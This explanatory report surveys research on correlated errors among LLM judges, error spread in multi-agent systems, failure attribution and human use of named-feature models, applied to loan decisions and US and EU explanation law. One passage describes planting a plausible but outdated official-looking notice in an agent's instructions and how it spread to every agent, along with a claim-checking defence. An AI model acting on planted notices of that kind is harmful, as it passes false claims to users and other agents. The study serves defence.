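Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested whether different judges make independent mistakes. They took 5,003 pairs from seven public benchmarks with human judgments and divided the pairs into nine panels. Each pair consisted of a text and a criterion for judging it, such as a learner's essay and its grammar. Other texts included chemistry answers, chatbots' health advice and dialogue.

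Three of the judges were language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. Only the language models reason before they answer, so one might expect the two kinds of model to make mistakes in different places.

The language models judged every pair twice, once with a separate request for each criterion and once with the whole rubric in a single request. When the language models used separate requests, Jev did significantly better than a language model in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. Jev judged all nine panels for about six cents, and the language models cost 29 to 325 times as much.

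To measure shared mistakes, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 wrong answers Jev was most confident about in each of the seven panels that mostly use graded levels. The three language models had given 252 verdicts on these 84 pairs, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer.

Independent judges would also agree sometimes, especially if they were all stricter than people. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore counted how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other pairs with the same criterion and human label. From these counts, they expected 50.3% of the verdicts to match if the models judged independently. They repeated the comparison under other conditions, including with more expensive models from the same three companies.

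| How the language models judged | Repeated Jev's confident errors | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion per request | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Whole rubric in one request | 96.8% | 50.7% |
| One criterion, high reasoning effort | 97.2% | 51.2% |
| One criterion, more expensive models | 94.8% | 52.0% |

Separate requests made almost no difference. The Decider's confident errors showed a similar pattern, with 86.5% of verdicts repeating them where independence predicts 47.9%.

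The 96.0% comes from a small sample, and many of the errors in it are debatable. On the panels with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of the 72 pairs. The label in such cases is a rounded average of different opinions, so judges who agree with each other but not with the label may not be wrong. But when Rao and Callison-Burch counted all of Jev's errors, the language models also repeated them more often than expected, by 19 to 34 points on six of the graded panels and by about 9 points on the essays.

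Combining the judges brought little benefit. The median of their verdicts was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch also simulated a system that uses Jev's answer when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to one of the three language models. This system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with confidence thresholds chosen on the test data.

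A lender that asks five agents the same question should therefore expect much less than 99% accuracy, even if the agents come from different companies. Five copies of one model with different prompts will probably share even more mistakes. To make the mistakes more independent, the lender would do better to use another source of information, such as the bank's payment records, than another model that reads the same statement.

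The evidence is less direct for evaluators that answer different questions. Rao and Callison-Burch measured whether judges share mistakes on the same question, not whether an evaluator that is wrong about income also tends to be wrong about missed payments. Sunkavalli's study of halo effects came closer to testing this, and separate calls did help in that study. Separate calls can reduce the influence of one criterion on another, but two models can still misread a document in the same way.

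### What "17 times more errors" means

Most systems of agents do more than vote. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared five architectures:

- Single: one agent does the whole task.
- Independent: several agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralised: the agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- Centralised: an orchestrator divides up the work and checks the results before combining them.
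- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the agents, which also exchange some messages directly.

The experiments covered 260 combinations of architecture, model and task, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six tasks were web browsing, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a command line. Teams of agents had the same total budget as single agents.

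The paper's best-known figures are that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that the teams failed 17 times as often, because the single agent failed on 53% of tasks. Even a team that always failed would have less than twice that error rate.

Kim and colleagues define error amplification in two ways. The task-level version is the share of tasks a team fails divided by the share a single agent fails. The trace-level version measures the extra work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from the amount of text in the agents' logs. The 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level figures. The table's task-level column is calculated from the average success rates.

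| Architecture | Tasks completed | Task-level amplification | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level ratio, slightly higher than these averages imply. Either way, the effect on final answers is modest. The trace-level figure didn't significantly predict success once their statistical model included the other coordination measures.

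The differences between tasks were much larger. On financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because separate agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. On Minecraft planning, centralised teams lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent teams to 17.0%. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed any work.

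A loan application is more like the financial task if the lender can examine income and payment history separately. The poor results of independent agents suggest that splitting up a task gains little unless something properly compares or combines the outputs. They aren't evidence against voting or weighted sums, because the program that joined the agents' outputs used neither.

### Mistakes that spread and change form

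An evaluator can inherit another evaluator's mistake if it reads that evaluator's output, but not if it reads only the original documents. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) and gave it 140 questions about company accounts. After the researcher agent extracted the figures, a program planted 346 errors, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

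In one example, the researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates from this that costs rose by 8.3%, and the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain problems. The reviewer, without the source documents, approves the report as well reasoned. Errors like this became harder to notice at each stage. GPT-4o, also without the sources, spotted 72.0% of them in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

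Singh and Pawar then added a program that compared the agents' figures with the correct ones. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained at the end, compared with 58.4% with one check after the last agent and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. They conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one.

That conclusion is too strong, because the checks between agents could pass corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only detect errors. A final check that sent the report back for rewriting might have worked much better. All the checks also had correct figures to compare against, which a lender often won't have.

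The three checks often missed the same errors. Individually, they missed 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, respectively. Together they missed 23.1%, compared with the 10.6% expected if their misses had been independent, probably because the same program tends to miss the same figures, such as those an agent has rewritten in other units. The check after the researcher caught 75.4% of errors by itself, and the other two added only 1.5 percentage points.

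Correcting errors along the way also made the reports less coherent. Their quality score was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 when the only check came at the end. In about a third of the cases the program caught, the next agent left out the wrong figure without adding the right one.

#### How one claim reaches every agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a single false claim spreads in six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. They gave the first agent instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, and a reviewer on the team didn't reliably prevent this.

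Xie and colleagues model this like the spread of an infection. If m of the agents that an agent listens to have accepted the claim, the chance that it accepts the claim in the next round is

1 − (1 − β)^m

where β is the chance of picking it up from any one of them. In teams where all the agents read each other's messages, they estimated β at 0.37. An agent that hears the claim from one colleague then has a 37% chance of accepting it, and one that hears it from three has a 75% chance. The model also includes δ, the chance per round that an agent drops the claim. The estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents that had accepted the claim hardly ever gave it up.

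How far the claim spread also depended on where it started. In the LangGraph framework, it reached every agent when planted with the central agent, but only 9.7% of agents when planted with an outlying one.

This experiment is close to a worst case, since agents normally accept their instructions as true. When Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages, without making them look official, the claims usually disappeared. The main exception was a set of maths and logic problems in the framework MetaGPT, where 46.7% of final results contained the error.

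The proposed remedy is a program that intercepts messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and passes on those the record supports. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence, to be rewritten. It passes on uncertain claims with a warning or, in the stricter settings, checks them against outside evidence.

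The tests covered three frameworks and included false claims disguised as official notices. Between 89% and 94% of runs ended without the error, depending on how strict the program was, compared with 32% when each agent reviewed its own messages. With the program, a usable result took between 21,000 and 58,000 tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), compared with about 13,000 for self-review.

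Sending claims back was essential. When Xie and colleagues removed that step, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, hardly more than the 2.2% with no protection. The stricter checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A lender would need a similar source, such as access to payment records.

#### Choosing which agent to check

Checking every message takes a lot of work, so a developer may want to know which agent's messages most need checking. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) run each agent with and without a planted error and measure how much its output changes. They then combine these measurements along the route to the final answer. In a simplified case, if one agent passes on 80% of the change in its input and the next passes on 50%, then 40% reaches the end. The full method tracks four kinds of error, including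 factual mistakes and claims that the source doesn't support, so each agent has a table of numbers instead of a single percentage.

The predicted effects tracked the systems' actual responses fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a regression that skipped the intermediate steps. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent the method picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. This comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from picking the right agent.

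A lender that uses a weighted sum can skip these measurements for its aggregator, because it can calculate from the weights how much a wrong answer changes the score.

### Finding the stage that failed

Ought kept steps separate partly because this makes mistakes easier to find. Researchers have tested this by giving language models the log of a failed run and asking which agent was responsible and at which step the run went wrong, a task they call failure attribution.

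The best-known benchmark for failure attribution is Who&When. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in the original 2025 study named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested newer models in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). On short logs (nine steps on average), Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 67% of the time and the right step 51% of the time. On long logs (29 steps on average), it named the right agent 82% of the time but the right step only 36% of the time. The long-log percentages are consistent with a test set of just 28 logs, in which case a different result on one log would change them by almost four points.

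*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar gap between naming the agent and naming the step for every method it compares. Naming the agent is easier partly because there are fewer agents than steps, and a guess that gets the step wrong can still get the agent right.

A model's hidden layers may hold more information about the failure than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden values of seven small open models. For one, Qwen 7B, the best prompt found the right step in 14% of the short logs, and the probe found it in 48%. Named stages and methods for reading hidden layers may therefore work well together, though their advocates usually present them as rivals.

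#### What the log contains

Logs often record what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete logs, including every agent's inputs. Their best method found the responsible component 65.9% of the time and the decisive step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and a description of the system, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Rerunning the system from a suspected step, to see whether a change there would have helped, raised step accuracy only to 33.3%.

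It isn't always clear what to blame for an error. If one agent makes a mistake and the verifier meant to catch it doesn't, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, but someone else might blame the agent. Before discussing the cases, their experts agreed only moderately well about which step was at fault (0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and somewhat better about which component was (0.72).

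#### Scores that come from shortcuts

High scores on such tests can also mislead. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose developers planted the errors. On its logs from a text-game agent, a simple word-based classifier that looked at each step in isolation found every planted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%.

In those logs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels found at least 99.7% of the errors, but they had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the models' accuracy dropped by 31 to 99 points.

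Mistakes that agents make on their own are a better guide to practice than planted ones. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1 located 54.5% of these unplanted mistakes and a classifier that read one turn at a time located 20.0%, although the classifier did better on planted errors. On a third benchmark, where several agents could be at fault, GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 20.7% of cases. By a more lenient score, it did no better than always naming every agent.

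#### Tracing a wrong loan decision

These benchmarks mostly involve agents that write freely over many steps, which makes it hard to tell where an error began. The loan officer has three named answers and a visible formula, and can calculate that changing the answer about the missed payment is the only single change that could reverse the refusal. The officer therefore knows to check that answer first, and can use the bank's records to find out whether it is wrong.

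The arithmetic helps less as the number of evaluators grows, because many different combinations of small errors could have produced the same wrong decision. It also helps less when an applicant doesn't repay an approved loan. One of the evaluators' answers may have been wrong, but it is also possible that every answer was right and the applicant defaulted because of something no evaluator assessed, or because they later lost their job.

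## Whether people understand and correct decisions better

In the loan example, the officer always notices the false report of a missed payment, checks it against the bank's records and corrects it. Real officers may not check, or may overrule an evaluator that was right. Only experiments with people can show how often they make these mistakes, and most research on named features has tested the models without people using them.

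### Earlier experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested transparent models in general. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or only its estimate.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model best predicted its output. But seeing the weights didn't make people follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

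The features in that study were plain facts about an apartment, such as its number of bathrooms, so any mistake lay in how the model combined them. A system of named evaluators also makes mistakes about the features themselves, and people may catch these more easily.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* that explanations with more than 32 features were much less useful to people. That rules out most of the larger systems described so far, including CHiLL, which uses 105 questions about X-ray reports, unless the officer or doctor sees only the answers that contributed most to the decision.

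Bogani and colleagues describe two small later studies that let people work with named features, and the weaknesses of each. Das and colleagues (2023) found that explanations based on named features improved people's play in two game-like tasks, with 15 people per group. They compared unaided play before and after a session with the explanations, so they tested training more than help with decisions. Furby and colleagues (2025) let people change the features in a Blackjack task and found some benefit, mainly when the model was less accurate. Their study had 13 people per group and no group that worked without the model.

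### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two much larger studies, with 705 participants in all. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the second, whether a photographed bird was a Le Conte's or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items, got no feedback, and had a chance of a £5 bonus for accuracy.

The model was a concept bottleneck model with six yes/no features and a linear rule. The email features included "time pressure" and "reply request", and the bird features included "striped chest" and "white throat". Participants worked with one of four levels of support:

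- No support: they saw only the email or photograph.
- Label only: they also saw the model's answer.
- Fixed features: they saw the answer and which of the six features the model had detected.
- Adjustable features: they could also switch any feature on or off and see whether the answer changed.

The researchers chose each person's ten items so that the model was right on eight. Someone who always copied the model would score 80%. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly. The "about" figures in the last column are calculated from the other averages and could be off by four or five points.

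| Support | Emails | Birds | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 | about 69 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 | 85 | about 55 |
| Fixed features | 83 | 82 | 90 | about 50 |
| Adjustable features | 83 | 83 | 89 | 60 |

People did better on emails with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three kinds did not differ significantly. Features seemed to help when the model was wrong. People with fixed features classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. People with adjustable features saw the same information but had no clear advantage over the label-only group, so the finding needs to be replicated.

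On birds, both groups that saw features did significantly better than people without support, and the label-only group did not. But the gap between seeing features and seeing only the label was just three or four points and wasn't significant, so these results don't establish that features help more than a label alone.

The last column covers birds that the model got wrong. On these, people seem to have done best with no help, and fixed features seem to have protected them from the model's mistakes no better than the label alone did. None of these differences was statistically clear, because each person saw only two such birds. Still, a detailed explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, and the bird study doesn't rule this out.

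No group as a whole scored more than three points above what it would have scored by copying the model. For a lender, that is a small gain for the time an officer spends, though the lender may have other reasons to involve an officer.

The researchers excluded 38% of participants from the bird analysis, mostly for failing attention checks. Two thirds of those failures were in the group without support. The people who remained in that group were probably more attentive than average, which would make the support look less helpful than it was.

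### Who used the controls

About a third of the people who could adjust the features never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the bird study). The others mostly made sensible changes. The bird group as a whole changed 33% of the features that the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. For the email group, the figures were 22% and 9%.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never used the controls, the rest scored 86% on birds, significantly more than the label-only group's 79%. This is the best result for named features in either study, but it compares people who chose to make the effort of using the controls with everyone in the label-only group. The averages imply that the people who ignored the controls scored about 77%, slightly below the label-only group. They may have done worse because they didn't use the controls or because they were less interested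 in the task.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because leaving out the same kind of people made no comparable difference in the email study. Their own statistics weaken this argument. In the bird study, leaving out the non-users raised the group's odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) from 1.39 to 1.89 times those of the label-only group. In the email study, doing so raised them from 1.15 to 1.41 times. The second increase is smaller, and the resulting difference between the groups wasn't significant, but it went in the same direction.

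Comparing answers within the group gives better evidence. People answered correctly on 88% of the birds where they changed a feature and 79% of those where they changed nothing, and the pattern held among people who used the controls at least once. But the instructions also asked people to adjust the features when they agreed with the model's answer but disagreed with its features. So people may have made some changes after they had already reached a judgement, on birds that were easy to see clearly.

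Comparing everyone who got adjustable features with everyone who got fixed ones avoids these problems, because the researchers decided who got which. The two groups scored 83% and 82% on birds, and both scored 83% on emails, so offering the controls made almost no difference. Using the controls may have helped, and an experiment that required everyone to check each feature could settle whether it did.

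#### Why corrections helped with birds only

On emails, people did no better on items where they changed a feature (82%) than on items where they didn't (83%). Bogani and colleagues think this is because the email features were more subjective. When two of the researchers labelled the items themselves, they agreed on 90% of the bird features and 74% of the email features.

A simpler reason may be that corrections had little room to improve accuracy on the emails. The ordinary model classified 92.3% of the test emails correctly. With perfect corrections, meaning the dataset's own feature labels in place of the model's predictions, the linear rule reached only 93%. On birds, the same substitution raised accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. A lender could run this calculation on past applications before asking its officers to check anything.

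The email model was accurate even though some of its evaluators were very poor. Its detector for emails that ask the reader to open an attachment found only 7% of them. The linear rule could still classify emails accurately using the other features, but anyone who looked at the "attachment interaction" box on such an email would usually have seen a mistake.

Mistakes like that can make people doubt a correct decision. In an exploratory analysis of the bird study, people who could not adjust the features were less likely to follow a correct answer when more of the features shown with it were wrong. People who could adjust the features did not show this trend. The difference between the groups was just significant, though neither group's trend was clear by itself. On a trust questionnaire, people who had used the controls were also less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system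 would do better than a novice. Their doubt may be reasonable, since the system is wrong one time in five.

These participants had no information that the model lacked. The researchers had even removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address could have given the answer away without the features. A loan officer may have information the model lacks, such as a letter from the applicant's bank, so corrections could help much more in lending than they did here, though none of these studies tested that.

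### Judging a text piece by piece

Developers who use one language model to grade another's writing also have to find and correct wrong judgements. In *Evalet*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a system that replaces a single score with ratings of many fragments of a text. For each criterion, a language model picks out the relevant fragments, describes what each one does, and rates it as positive or negative. The overall score is the share of positive ratings.

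For example, a text that explains the immune system to a young child might describe cells "shooting their special microscopic guns". The system labels this phrase as personification under "engagement" and as war-related imagery under "age appropriateness". A single score of 3 out of 5 wouldn't show that the phrase was the problem. The criteria are named in advance, as in a system of named evaluators, but the language model determines what to look for under each one.

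Ten people with experience of language models used this version and a holistic one to review horror stories and advertisements. The holistic version gave each text a score and a paragraph of justification. Both versions drew on the same judgements, so the experiment tested how the system presented them, not their quality.

In 15 minutes, participants found an average of 3.4 problems with the evaluations when they saw fragments and 2.3 when they saw holistic scores. Participants said that shorter passages were quicker to check and that they could compare the ratings of similar fragments from different texts. One said it was "easier to verify my trust", and helping people verify their trust is a better aim than getting them to trust the system more. With holistic scores, some accepted the evaluations without checking them, and others ignored them and read the texts themselves.

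The 48% gain comes from ten people and was barely statistically significant. Showing readers more small ratings also gives them more to disagree with. The researchers counted the problems people listed but did not establish which evaluations were wrong.

Fragments didn't clearly help participants find faults in the texts themselves. Participants found 2.7 faults with fragments and 3.6 with holistic scores, a difference that could be due to chance. With fragments, they felt much more confident that they could fix the faults they found (5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for holistic scores). But they also said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as a story's structure and coherence. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that separate questions do worst when the outcome depends on how the parts fit together.

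#### Finding a fault and fixing it

Participants then had ten minutes to correct two known faults in the evaluations. They could rewrite the criterion or give the evaluator examples of what to rate positively, rate negatively or ignore. Kim and colleagues tested each revised criterion on new texts and counted how often the fault no longer appeared.

| Task | Fragments | Holistic |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 77.0% | 72.7% |
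| Horror stories | 24.9% | 37.7% |

Each of these figures comes from only five people, so Kim and colleagues ran no significance tests. They have a plausible explanation for the result on horror stories. Participants working with fragments had to submit a whole fragment as an example, and some fragments were several sentences long, so the evaluator could learn from the wrong part. The holistic version let participants select just the phrase they meant.

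This kind of correction is more ambitious than the loan officer's because participants were trying to change how the evaluator would judge future texts. Participants found faults more easily with the system, but it did not reliably make fixing them easier.

### What a refused applicant is owed

Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union require lenders to explain refusals, but the two sets of rules ask for different things.

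#### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives applicants who are refused credit a right to know the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it considered or scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was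 too short.

A list of weighted features easily meets this standard, and the lender doesn't even have to disclose the weights. Butler and colleagues cite the Act as a reason for building systems like their credit-risk classifier, which weighs ten yes/no features.

The commentary also suggests ways to choose the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed. In the lender's formula, the lowest passing score is 0.5. Applicants with that score have a stable income, no long credit history and no missed payment, so they get 1.5 points for income and none for the other two factors. The applicant with the missed payment matches or beats them on income and credit history but gets 2 fewer points for payments, so "missed payment" is the reason to give.

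Another accepted method compares the applicant with everyone who applied, and its result can mislead. Suppose 80% of all applicants have a stable income and 60% have a long credit history, so the averages are 1.2 and 0.6 points. An applicant who has neither, and no missed payment, falls short on both. The lender could follow the commentary by listing income first and credit history second, but the notice would fail the prediction test because credit history never changes a decision in this formula. An applicant who spent years building a credit history would still be refused.

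Two features of real systems could make it hard for lenders to comply with the rule on accuracy. If an "income stability" evaluator actually responds to the type of employer, "income stability" arguably doesn't describe what the lender scored. If an unnamed side channel changed the decision, the lender must disclose a principal reason that it can't name.

The rules have changed recently, though not on this point. In a 2022 circular quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the CFPB said that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a later circular on the use of sample refusal forms, as the accounting firm Forvis Mazars reported in *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

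According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the withdrawal notice contained no objection to the content of any of these documents. The duty itself comes from the Act and the regulation, so withdrawing guidance doesn't cancel it. The CFPB then amended Regulation B, effective July 21, 2026. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which using a neutral-looking factor could count as discrimination because of its results. A postcode's influence on an evaluator's answers therefore carries less legal risk under this regulation than before, but it is just as hard for the applicant to detect.

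#### An explanation in the European Union

The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her creditworthiness automatically and found it too low. When she asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The other information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

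The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that this is a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

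The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. It also said that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

This standard is closer than the American one to the tests of prediction and correction. Under it, a list of weights may not be enough. Dun & Bradstreet described its method as "equal weighting", the simple rule that did well in Dawes's comparisons, but an Austrian court still found that the customer couldn't understand how her score had come about.

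A lender with named evaluators could write a much better letter: "We refused your application because our system found a missed payment in your bank statements. Without it, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can understand, check and dispute this explanation, and the formula guarantees that the second sentence is true.

The letter is harder to write when the evaluator's question is vaguer. "Our system judged your income unstable" names the criterion, but the Court referred to changes in the applicant's personal data, which here means the bank statements. The formula doesn't show which deposits affected the evaluator's result or what pattern would have counted as stable. To find out, the lender would have to edit a copy of the statements and rerun the evaluator. A lender with an end-to-end network could do the same, so named evaluators have less of an advantage here.

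The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but having an officer sign each refusal may not exempt a lender. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* that an earlier ruling applied the same rules to credit scores when another company "draws strongly" on them to decide about a contract.

The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers a right to human intervention when a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if the assessment isn't solely automated. This right includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic. Member states must apply the directive from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). If a refused applicant asks for human intervention and the reviewer has only the same bank statements and a row of switches, the sparrow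 study gives little reason to expect a better decision. The applicant's own documents, such as an employment contract or a letter from the bank, are more likely to change the result.
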